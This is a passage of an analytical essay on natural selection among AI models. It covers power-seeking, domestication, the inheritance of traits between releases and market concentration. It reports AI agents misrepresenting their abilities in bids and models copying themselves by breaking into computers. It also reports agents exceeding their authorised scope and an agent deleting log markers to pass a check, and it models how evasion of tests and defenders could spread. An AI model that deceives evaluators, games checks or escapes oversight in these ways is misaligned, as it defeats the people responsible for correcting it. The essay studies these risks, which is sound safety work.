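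The last version tested remedies. Steadily improving the test's ability to tell good beliefs from harmful ones cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered scores. Rewriting the questions to target common deceptive beliefs, without improving the test's ability to recognise them, reduced the models' average value. Combining both with new variation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and increased average value, while scores stayed about the same. The paper concludes that developers need all three, but it did not test them in pairs, so one may be unnecessary.

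Under the selection formula, deceptive beliefs in this simulation have no advantage over beneficial ones, because both score equally well. They spread only by displacing beliefs that score worse. This is a weaker and perhaps more realistic claim than that deception gives an advantage. But the simulation assumes that harmful beliefs with excellent scores exist and are fairly common, and whether real models have them is disputed.

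### Why power-seeking might pay

Hendrycks argues that s is positive for selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. In his central example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may obey the law almost all the time, but when breaking it would be profitable and safe, it has an option that the first agent lacks, so over time it will tend to do better.

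Hendrycks describes how AI agents could gain power gradually. Managers check an agent's work closely at first, stop checking after months without a mistake, and eventually give it open-ended goals, bank accounts, and authority over other systems. An agent that seeks influence gains more from this trust than one that does not. Some agents become so embedded in power grids or financial systems that switching them off would be too disruptive. Companies with less successful agents copy the winners. Hendrycks calls this scenario hypothetical and far from certain, but he concludes that a few developers who build unselfish systems cannot prevent it, because others will build selfish systems that outcompete theirs.

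The argument about options is sound as far as it goes. An agent with an extra option can always decline to use it, so the option cannot hurt if nobody reacts to the agent having it. But people do react. Suppose, for illustration, that a power-seeking trait gives s = 0.2 in an ordinary generation. In a fraction d of generations the behaviour comes to light, customers leave, and the odds of the trait fall by half. The average growth advantage is then:

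0.2(1 − d) − 0.69d

This is zero when d is about 22%, so power-seeking loses ground over the long run if scandals happen more often than once in four or five generations. If they happen once in ten generations, s falls to 0.11 and the trait needs 35 generations to go from 2% to 50%. The result depends on how often people discover the behaviour and how strongly they respond. The response must also fall more heavily on the lineages with the trait, because a scandal that makes customers distrust all AI systems equally leaves the odds unchanged.

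Some evidence suggests that dishonesty, a related trait, helps agents compete when customers cannot check their claims. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, and they won more contracts by doing so. However, each agent adapted individually, and no population of agents grew or shrank. Lying in a bid is also very different from resisting human control.

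*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the bet-hedging model to this question. The two actions are now pursuing a task and following a rule of conduct, and again only the copies that choose the rewarded action reproduce. The paper compares lineages in a sandbox that rewards only finishing the task with lineages in a human environment that sometimes rewards good conduct.

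In the sandbox, a lineage whose copies all pursue the task grows 1.25 times as fast as one in which 80% pursue the task and 20% follow the rule, a growth advantage of 0.22. In a human environment that rewards conduct one generation in five, probability matching favours the 80/20 lineage, and the task-only lineage dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. The same trait can therefore be a clear advantage in training and fatal in use. The model probably exaggerates the risk in use, because customers rarely abandon a product all at once. If conduct mattered only one generation in a hundred, a task-only lineage would last a hundred generations on average, long enough to take over most of the market before it died out.

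Brennan and colleagues' results also show why an agent can break a rule it has. An agent that gives fixed weights to its task and its rule will break the rule almost every time once the task is valuable enough, even in situations where people never reward doing so. An agent that learns from experience comes to follow the rule about as often as people reward following it. Later training on tasks alone can undo this, although an agent with more experience of human judgments takes longer to change. The experiments used small neural networks, and Brennan and colleagues do not claim that commercial models work the same way.

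### Domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection but deny that it will therefore produce selfish systems. In *The Selfish Machine* they compare it to domestication. A sheepdog survives because a farmer likes how it behaves, whereas a wolf survives by competing with other animals. AI developers and customers are more like the farmer, since they select with foresight and can choose to reproduce only docile systems. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, the more that intelligent planners direct an evolutionary process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild.

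This reply depends on people preferring docile systems, and there is reason to think they do. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry notes that AI companies, regulators and consumers all want obedient and helpful systems, and that the resulting systems are often annoyingly cautious and flattering. He also cites a writer who found that newer models score better on alignment tests. However, the simulation of evolving values gives reason to distrust such scores, because a population can improve on a test without becoming any safer.

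The simulated market raises a second difficulty. It was a case of domestication, since Pilgrim and colleagues set the payment rules and controlled all reproduction, yet it still produced calculators that could not calculate. The researchers did not care enough about accuracy in the token market to pay for it, whereas a real owner would have noticed the errors and changed the rule. Domestication therefore protects people against traits they dislike and can see. The dispute is about whether power-seeking is such a trait.

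### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They consider systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and draw the distinction between human-controlled breeding and open ecosystems.

For ecosystems, there is evidence from computer experiments such as Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites, parasites of those parasites, and deception all evolved there, though nobody had asked for them. Both sides of the debate agree that when no person decides who reproduces, selection seems to favour selfish behaviour (a positive s).

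*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts breeding AI with breeding animals. Farmers have bred animals for traits that do not affect who is in control, such as woolliness in sheep. AI developers breed for intelligence, which helps a system deceive or evade people, so successful breeding could weaken control. The claim concerns correlated traits, as in the simulated market, and could be true even if nobody wants a power-seeking system.

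Boudry answers that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Chess programs now play far better than the best humans, and they are as easy to switch off as ever. In his view, a drive for self-preservation must come either from a programmer or from thousands of generations of selection in the wild. The chess comparison shows that a program can become more skilled without becoming harder to control, but a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that writes code and holds passwords could act on a bad tendency if it had one, so chess programs are weak evidence about how such agents will behave.

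Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also disagree with Boudry about who the breeders are. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and they think selection by so many independent users is closer to ecology than to farming. Boudry responds that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of uncoordinated breeders, who developed them in many different directions. A variety of breeders makes it less likely that all systems end up with the same undesirable character.

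This is an argument that diversity among customers protects against selection, and the formula partly supports it. The overall s is an average across buyers, so those who dislike a trait offset those who like it. But buyers with mostly different tastes can still all prefer a system that finishes the job. Different preferences also create niches, where a trait that most buyers reject can become common among the few who want it. Müller and colleagues mention one such niche, attackers who select for offensive ability. Boudry says this is still human malice and not blind evolution, which is true but not very reassuring if a single system of that kind can do serious harm.

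Boudry condensed these arguments into a letter to PNAS titled "Domesticated, not feral". Müller and colleagues replied in July that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures, and that the more useful a system is, the harder it tends to be to control. They added that AI systems in experiments had already copied themselves without explicit prompting, in one case by breaking into other computers. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but worry that it makes the move from breeding to an ecosystem possible.

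In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that developers cannot see inside their systems, but also responds that dog breeders managed well enough for thousands of years without knowing about genes. However, breeders could learn from their mistakes, because a vicious puppy harmed only a few people and showed them not to use its parents again. Müller and colleagues are concerned with failures that give no second chance.

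### Can a trait learn to pass the test?

Boudry says that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it does. But he also says that deception is currently bad for a model's prospects, because companies retrain models they catch deceiving and select against the behaviour in later releases. If companies do that, deception affects which models have successors, so the feedback loop he denies does exist. It works against deceptive models that companies catch and in favour of any they miss.

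How much protection testing gives depends on why some models escape detection. Suppose 2% of systems are power-seeking, s would be 0.2 without testing, and a developer's test catches 90% of the power-seeking systems before release. If the other 10% escape by luck, and their successors face the same 90% chance of being caught, each round of testing divides the odds that a system is power-seeking by ten. This lowers s to about −2.1, so the trait soon disappears.

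Now suppose those 10% escape because of something their successors inherit, such as a tendency to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test. The first round of testing cuts the share from 2% to 0.2%, but later rounds catch none. The trait still spreads at s = 0.2 and reaches half the population in 31 generations instead of 19.5, a delay of about three years.

Real tests presumably fall somewhere in between, and developers improve them over time. The calculation shows that catching 90% of bad systems could solve the problem almost completely or only delay it, and developers can't determine which from a high detection rate alone. Using several tests that work in different ways would help, because a system would have to inherit a way past all of them. The case for breeding is therefore strongest where developers look for power-seeking by many methods and keep changing them.

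### Selection outside human control

Imperfect control could do more harm outside the laboratory. The announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares it to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. The selection formula shows how quickly evasion can spread. Suppose that self-copying AI systems are loose on the internet, and that in each round defenders destroy 95% of the ordinary copies but none of those that can evade them. The odds of evasion then rise twentyfold per round, which makes s about 3. A form of evasion that began in one copy in a million would be in more than half of them after five rounds. These numbers are again only an illustration, and they assume that evasion does not make a system worse at copying itself.

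Boudry agrees that wild AI systems would be very hard to eliminate, and he thinks that some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He does not think this would be the end of the world, because defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and well-behaved AI systems could hunt the wild ones. The comparison with parasites is reassuring only if wild AI systems depend on people as parasites depend on their hosts. The HUN-REN announcement suggests that AI systems would instead compete with people for resources, in which case they would lose nothing if people disappeared.

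Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about how to act while the question is open. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores what people lose by forgoing a technology, and he blames it for avoidable deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

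A letter that followed in July addresses how to tell when AI systems are no longer just being bred. Rana and Singh propose that regulators check five properties of a system: whether it can copy itself, whether its changes persist, whether it can vary, whether anything selects among the variants, and how much access it has to the outside world. They would also require developers of powerful agents to record which prompts, memories and tools descend from which, and would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. The checks would show whether a population can evolve, but not the direction in which it is evolving. The records would be more useful for that, because an auditor could follow the descendants of systems with and without a power-seeking habit, compare how fast the two groups grow, and estimate s from actual use.

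## How long a model generation lasts and what it passes on

The selection formula measures time in generations, so we can turn its result into a date only if we know how long a generation lasts. Release dates give a first estimate. The formula also assumes that a system with a trait leaves successors with the same trait. How much of a trait survives from one model to the next depends on how developers build the new model, and we have less evidence about this than about generation length.

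### How often developers release models

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in between. These five steps took an average of 78 days each (392 days in total), a little less than the three months in the running example.

The average interval between releases depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of releases counted in between, and that number is debatable. According to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026), OpenAI's documentation also has guides to GPT-5.1 and to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's release notes describe GPT-5.3 Instant, a model for ordinary chat. If GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 count as one release each, there are seven intervals and the average falls to 56 days.

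Releases came faster still after the summer of 2026. OpenAI's own list has GPT-5.6 on 9 July, Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Its *Product News and Updates* adds GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems and released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, according to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) gives the same date. In late November endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions, listed nothing newer except a voice model. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the next step after GPT-6 Astra, the average stays at 78 days.

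Anthropic's Sonnet line moved more slowly over an earlier period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, an average of about five months between releases. This average leaves out an improved 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024 under the old name. The two periods barely overlap, so the difference in pace between the companies may only mean that the whole industry sped up.

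| Releases that count as generations | Average interval | Time from 2% to 50% at s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-6 only | 392 days | 21 years |
| Sonnet models, June 2024 to September 2025 | about 5 months | 8 years |
| OpenAI's main models, GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 78 days | 4.1 years |
| The same, with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 | 58 days | 3.1 years |
| Every OpenAI language model, 9 July to 17 November 2026 | 22 days | 1.2 years |

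Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* describes Astra as an entirely new family, which gives the first row some support.

The last column assumes a growth advantage of 0.2 per generation however short the generation is. This is probably wrong, because customers who have three weeks to notice that one model is better will switch less than customers who have three months. If the advantage shrinks in proportion to the interval, 0.2 per three months is 0.8 per year, and the trait takes just under five years in every row. Frequent releases speed up selection only if market shares also change faster.

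### When a release is a generation

Many releases do not complete a generation, because too little competition or inheritance has taken place since the last one. On 10 February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its tone more measured, and on 28 May, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it changed GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers easier to read. Both updates adjusted models already in use. GPT-6.1 Sol came seven days after GPT-6 Sol, too soon for customers to have judged the first and for OpenAI to have trained the second on the result. GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised version, and Astra and Sol look more like siblings than parent and child.

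Even a full successor may be trained too early to reflect customers' response to the model before it. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the model a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, which is roughly where its main training data end. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public ten weeks later, so customers' opinions of it cannot have shaped most of what Astra learned. Some feedback did get in at later stages of development. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI built a new safety test from that incident in time for Astra's launch.

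Release dates measure the time between sibling models, which is shorter than the time between parent and child. Human parents can likewise have a child every two years, although a human generation lasts 25 years or more. Astra came out only 56 days after GPT-5.6 but 126 days after its own knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's main releases come about three months apart, but a full round of competition and inheritance probably takes four months or more.

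Retirement dates give a rough check on how long a generation lasts. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after its release, though developers could still use it through the API. In May the company retired o3 and GPT-4.5 as it removed older models that few people used. Such retirements move users all at once from one OpenAI model to another, so they provide little evidence about competition between companies.

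### What a successor inherits

The selection formula leaves out changes that occur between a parent and its successor. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1972 and which Harris derives at the start of his paper, includes them. It splits the change in the average value of any trait into two parts:

change in average = covariance(relative growth, trait) + average(successor's value − parent's value)

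The first part is selection, which is positive when systems with more of the trait grow faster. The second part, calculated over the systems that reproduce, is zero if successors resemble their parents exactly. For AI models, the second part may often be larger.

OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the targets they had permission to touch. Without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Competition with a selection coefficient of s = 0.2 moves a trait that half of all systems have by about five percentage points per generation, so no plausible amount of selection could have produced such a large change in one generation.

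The result should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI wrote the test after the Hugging Face incident and presumably trained Astra with the same lessons in mind. The improvement also may not have lasted. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If a trait disappears in one model and returns in the next, successors are not inheriting it faithfully.

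How faithful does inheritance have to be? Suppose that the successor of a system with the trait keeps it with probability h, and that no other system acquires it. While the trait is rare, its share grows by a factor of h·e^s per generation, so it spreads only if h is above e^−s. For s = 0.2 the threshold is 82%. Above the threshold, the trait levels off at a share of

(h·e^s − 1)/(e^s − 1)

With h = 90% and s = 0.2, the trait levels off at about 45% of the market, however many generations pass. Competition that seems strong enough to spread a trait through most of the market can fail to do so if one successor in ten loses it.

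A shared base model should have the highest h of all the ways a model can inherit. If a developer continues training a copy of the old weights, the new model keeps whatever the further training does not change. The same is true when many firms fine-tune one set of open weights, so products under different brands can have the same hidden tendencies.

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody intended to copy. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a fondness for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. After training, the second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%, although the numbers contained no references to animals. The effect mostly vanished when teacher and student had different base models. A hidden tendency would therefore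 normally stay within one model family, but a visible habit could still spread between companies, because a student trained on records full of unnecessary requests for administrator rights will learn to make them too.

Reused data connect lineages more loosely. Training on the same public text gives different companies' models shared blind spots, but that text contains little that is specific to one company's model unless it includes that model's writing.

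Companies can spread a trait quickly by copying a training method, without copying any weights or data. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. By the end of February 2025 Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all had models that did something similar. The ability spread across the industry in about six months without o1 having to take its rivals' customers. A copied method spreads an unwanted trait only if the method itself produces that trait. If rewarding agents only for finished tasks makes them take more access than they need, the trait could arise separately in the models of every company that adopts such training, and the value of h for any one lineage would hardly matter.

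We do not know h for power-seeking in commercial models. The owl experiment tested a harmless preference, and OpenAI's scope test covers two models from one company.

### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao compare these routes mathematically in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, starting from the bet-hedging model with its two actions, A and B. The environment has favoured A with probability a, and most of the population splits its members accordingly. Then the probability changes permanently to b. A small fraction q₀ of the population happens to have the new best split already. Lo and Zhao ask how many generations the whole population needs to adapt.

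Their measure is the growth that the population loses by having the wrong split. A lineage that still follows the old split loses, in each generation,

Δ = b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a))

Δ is also the average rise per generation in the log odds of the adapted lineage, so it serves as the growth advantage s. In the paper's numerical example, a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, which gives Δ = 0.081, and the adapted lineage starts at one in ten thousand.

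Under pure selection, which Lo and Zhao call Darwinian, neither lineage changes its behaviour and the population improves only as the adapted lineage takes over. The expected time grows like log(1/q₀)/Δ as q₀ shrinks. In the example, the adapted lineage needs about 114 generations to reach half the population. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the loss took 145 generations on average to fall to 1% of its starting value, close to the 141 generations calculated from the selection formula. The calculation uses the fact that the loss varies roughly with the square of the distance from the best split, so the loss falls to 1% when the distance falls to 10%, which happens when the adapted lineage makes up 90% of the population. If nobody has the new behaviour at the start, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation.

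In the second mechanism, called Lamarckian, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. Each generation of the old lineage closes a fraction λ of the distance between its behaviour and the best behaviour. With λ = 10%, the distance falls to about a tenth of its initial value after 22 generations. The starting share q₀ of adapted members hardly affects how long this takes, and even a population that starts with none gets equally close in a bounded time.

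The original carriers of the good behaviour gain almost no market share from this, because their advantage fades as everyone else learns. In the example, their share typically rises only from 0.01% to about 0.015%. Someone tracking market shares would see almost no selection while the behaviour spread to the entire population.

Learning beats selection in the long run only if the learning rate λ exceeds 1 − e^−Δ, which is 7.8% in the example. When Lo and Zhao set λ to 1%, learning took 223 generations, longer than selection alone.

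The third mechanism adds search. In each generation the old lineage produces n variants of itself. Each variant closes a random part of the remaining distance, up to a limit that reflects how hard the problem is. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. If a variant can close at most half of the remaining distance, the population needs 6.2 generations with one variant and 3.9 with ten. Twenty variants are hardly better than ten, because even the best can only halve the distance. For easy problems, where one variant can close nearly all of the distance, the gain from adding variants keeps growing roughly with the logarithm of n.

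A developer that cares only about speed should therefore produce as many variants as it can. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In September 2026 the company announced a proposed solution that about 10,000 agents, working in parallel, had found in 88 hours. A developer that watches its costs would produce fewer variants. If each variant costs 5% as much as a round of learning, the total cost is lowest with five variants when one variant can close half the distance, and with three when it can close a fifth. Such a developer would therefore produce fewer variants for harder problems, which is a little worrying if safety properties turn out to be hard to achieve.

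The model optimistically assumes that every attempt at learning or search moves in the right direction and that only the distance is uncertain. Lo and Zhao's safety result comes from relaxing this assumption. If the evaluator prefers a split other than the truly best one, the lineage approaches the evaluator's preferred split exactly as fast as it would have approached the best one. Its scores improve throughout, and extra variants only bring it to the wrong behaviour sooner.

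Selection can still correct the mistake, because in this model it depends on actual reproduction and not on the evaluator, but the correction is slow when the error is small. If the right split is 60% and the evaluator favours 50%, the lineage is close to the wrong target after about six generations. The correctly adapted lineage, starting at one in ten thousand of the population, would then have a growth advantage of only 0.02 and would need more than 450 generations to reach half.

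### Change without rival lineages

According to the selection argument against diversity, competition cannot change a population whose members are all alike. This is true of only the first of the three mechanisms. A company with a single line of models creates variety whenever it trains several candidates and keeps one, so the line can shift toward whatever scores well on the company's tests, even without competitors. A world with one AI lineage would therefore be less protected from gradual change than the selection formula implies.

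Copying weakens the argument in a similar way. Suppose that in each generation, 5% of the systems without a trait acquire it because their developers imitate a successful competitor. Starting from 2%, the trait reaches half of all systems in about 13 generations, even if market shares don't change. Selection alone takes 19.5 generations when s = 0.2. Diversity still matters because some system must have the trait before others can copy it, but one visible example is enough, and its market share hardly matters.

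How much less dangerous this makes diversity depends on what the tests and customers reward. In Lo and Zhao's model, the target stays the same however many lineages there are. In a real market, a company without competitors might be under less pressure to reward agents that finish the job by any means, since its customers have nowhere else to go. So the model shows that a single lineage can change quickly, but not that it would change in the same direction as a lineage in a crowded market. Learning and search can also remove a trait, as OpenAI's scope test suggests. The evaluator decides the direction of change, which it does not do under pure selection.

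The wrong-target result also supports diversity. Selection could correct the evaluator's mistake only because a lineage with the right behaviour still existed. If every developer had copied the same flawed test, or if there were only one developer, no better lineage would have been left to outgrow the faulty ones. Diversity helps in this way against mistakes that hurt performance, which customers eventually notice. It does not help against a power-seeking trait that makes a system more successful, because market selection would favour that trait.

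### AI systems that design their successors

In Lo and Zhao's model, an outside evaluator checks each variant, and every change is a step along one line between two behaviours. Harris drops both simplifications. His programs sit on an endlessly branching tree, where any step can be large and no program ever reappears. Each program proposes successors with probabilities that depend only on how the program works and that nobody controls. Humans decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, and Harris calls this amount fitness.

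Harris shows that fitness need not rise over time, even though humans give more computing power to better programs. The simplest counterexample is a tree with no branches, in which each program designs exactly one successor and every successor is a little worse. Humans have no other programs to fund, so fitness falls. He grants that it would be odd for a capable system to design worse ones, but suggests that a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step toward later success.

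In the long run, the fitness of a program's whole line of descent matters more than the fitness of the program itself. Suppose program X has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program Y and all its descendants have fitness 2. Starting from equal amounts, X's line leads 3 to 2 after one generation, but trails 3 to 4 after two and 3 to 8 after three. Harris calls a line's long-run average growth factor its lineage exponent. A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's line. When these averages settle down, lines below the best one gradually lose their share of the population. Judging programs by their first results would have favored some of these declining lines.

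Two further conditions bring back some of the expected improvement. If fitness has a maximum and every program has at least a probability η of designing a successor as good as itself, the population's long-run growth factor is at least η times that maximum. With η = 10%, this only guarantees a tenth of the maximum, and average fitness can keep rising and falling indefinitely.

The second condition, which he calls locking, is stronger. Each program must have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself, so good designs can no longer disappear by accident. Locked copies of the best design so far multiply at that design's rate and eventually crowd out everything worse, and any better design that appears also leaves locked copies. If fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value. Without a limit this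 can fail, because a much fitter new program may vastly outnumber the older locked copies and then design mostly useless successors.

Developers can partly reproduce locking by keeping a model's old weights so they can go back to them. Removing a model from ChatGPT but leaving it available to programmers preserves a copy, though that copy gets little further use.

Locking ensures success only at what humans reward. Harris notes that if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome can be disastrous even when nearly all programs have close to the maximum fitness, because a tiny fraction of poor ones is still running.

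His result on deception also uses locking. Each program now has a capability and a strategy for deceiving its human evaluators, and its fitness is the sum of their contributions. Deception makes it neither easier nor harder for a program to design a more capable successor. Under locking, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, which requires both contributions to be at their maximum. The population therefore ends up as capable and as deceptive as possible, even if deception contributes very little to fitness.

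The theorem does not specify how fast selection acts, and a trait that contributes little to fitness would spread slowly. Suppose capability contributes 10 to fitness and deception can add 1. Among equally capable programs, the deceptive ones then grow 10% faster per generation, and deception needs 41 generations to go from 2% to 50% of the population. If capability contributes 100, deception needs about 390. If the two contributions simply add up, selection for deception weakens as capability improves, because deception becomes a smaller part of success. But they may not simply add up. A system that is better at everything is probably also better at misleading people, and the advantage from deception would then grow with capability.

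Another simplification Harris lists is that programs in his model cannot merge or reuse parts of one another, which rules out distillation and copied methods. This probably makes evolution in his model too slow. If programs could share parts, a way of fooling evaluators that arose in one lineage could be combined with the capabilities of another without either lineage having to outcompete the others.

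Harris tentatively advises basing reproduction on objective, automated tests and leaving out human judgment, so that systems gain nothing by fooling people. He accepts that systems might still find ways to game such tests. Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 experiment in which AI agents rewrote their own code and the successful versions left descendants. One descendant got a perfect score on a check for invented tool use (claiming to have run a program when it had not) by deleting the log markers that the check relied on, even though there was no human judge to deceive. Lo and Zhao give nearly the opposite advice to Harris's. They ask for more human oversight, with people who examine what the tests encourage and can reject a change that scores well. A developer could follow both by letting automated tests decide which systems reproduce and giving people only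 a veto. Systems that can fool the people with the veto would still have an advantage, but only in cases where someone would otherwise have stopped them.

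## How fast the market concentrates on the winning models

Shifts in market share are a form of selection, and their speed is the growth advantage s in the selection formula. Once the market has settled on one winner, it has lost both the hedge against sudden catastrophe and any further selection among lineages. Shares can shift a great deal without the market becoming more concentrated, for example when a challenger overtakes the leader and ends up with about the same lead the old leader had.

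### The effective number of lineages

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared market shares. The effective number of lineages is one divided by that sum. Unlike a simple count, it gives a lineage with 60% of the market more weight than one with 0.1%. Five lineages with equal shares have an effective number of 5, but if one has 80% of the market and the other four have 5% each, the effective number is about 1.5.

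Suppose, for illustration, that five lineages start out equal and have growth advantages of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 per generation. Each lineage's size after t generations is proportional to e^(st), so the effective number is:

(Σ e^(st))² / Σ e^(2st)

| Generations | Leader's share | Smallest share | Effective number | Variance of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 5.0 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 43% | 5.8% | 3.5 | 0.015 |
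| 10 | 64% | 1.2% | 2.1 | 0.0075 |
| 20 | 86% | 0.03% | 1.3 | 0.0018 |

The last column gives the variance of the growth advantages, weighted by market share, which measures how much selection among lineages is left. After twenty generations (five years in the running example), less than a tenth of that variance remains.

Protection against total failure lasts longer. If we replace N with the effective number in the shared-failure formula, with p = 10% and ρ = 0.6, the chance of total failure rises from 6.0% to 6.3% after ten generations and 8.0% after twenty, compared with 10% for a single lineage. This substitution is rough, and it is optimistic because it assumes that the small lineages could take over the leader's work.

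### The speed of the shift from OpenAI to Anthropic

Revenue gives a rough measure of how fast market shares move. It is usually reported as annualized revenue, or run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Around the end of 2025, Anthropic's run rate was a little over $9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and OpenAI's was about $20 billion. Anthropic's had reached about $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and in August Fortune (2026) reported over $40 billion for OpenAI. The log odds of Anthropic's share against OpenAI's rose by 1.28 in seven months, or 0.55 per three months.

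In late September, several outlets reported a run rate for OpenAI of close to $70 billion, but on the company's usual accounting method it was $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained in October that OpenAI had raised its figure to match Anthropic's method because investors wanted a direct comparison. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI usually records only its own share of certain partner sales. Comparing the $70 billion with Anthropic's July figure gives a growth advantage of only about 0.24, which made the estimate above look much too high.

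Using the same method throughout matters more than which method is used. If Anthropic's method always raised OpenAI's revenue by the same proportion, the choice of method would not affect the change in log odds. The 0.24 comes from using OpenAI's own method for 2025 and Anthropic's for September 2026, so it would be about right only if OpenAI had almost no such partner sales in 2025.

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $71 billion on 30 September to $81 billion on 31 October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

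| Date | Anthropic run rate | OpenAI run rate | Ratio | Change in log odds since the row above, per three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $20 billion | 0.45 | |
| July–August 2026 | $65 billion | $40 billion | 1.63 | +0.55 |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | $50 billion | 1.42 | −0.20 |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion | 1.62 | +0.40 |

Over the ten months, Anthropic's advantage averaged 0.38 per three months, between the two values of s in the running example. However, all of the shift took place by July, and the ratio was the same in October. If the ten-month average continued for two more years, Anthropic would have 97% of the two companies' combined revenue, but at the pace since July its share would stay the same.

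The companies' booked revenue supports both readings. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that is an advantage for Anthropic of about 0.36 per three months. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that revenue grew nearly 50% at OpenAI and about 47% at Anthropic in that quarter, so the ratio hardly changed.

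Most of these numbers are unaudited. The most reliable is Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, because a company going public in the United States must include audited annual accounts in its prospectus. Figures for part of a year can be unaudited, and Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, the *Form S-1* (2026) it filed on 26 October, warns that its information may change. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from investor presentations and anonymous sources. Run rates are the least reliable, since accounting rules do not define them. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding active subscriptions to a projection of recent usage. Critics cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* object that run rates typically extrapolate from a single month.

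The two-company market did not become more concentrated, despite the large shift in shares. Its effective number of companies was 1.75 at the end of 2025, when OpenAI led, and 1.89 in October 2026, when Anthropic led and OpenAI still had a large share.

### What revenue shares leave out

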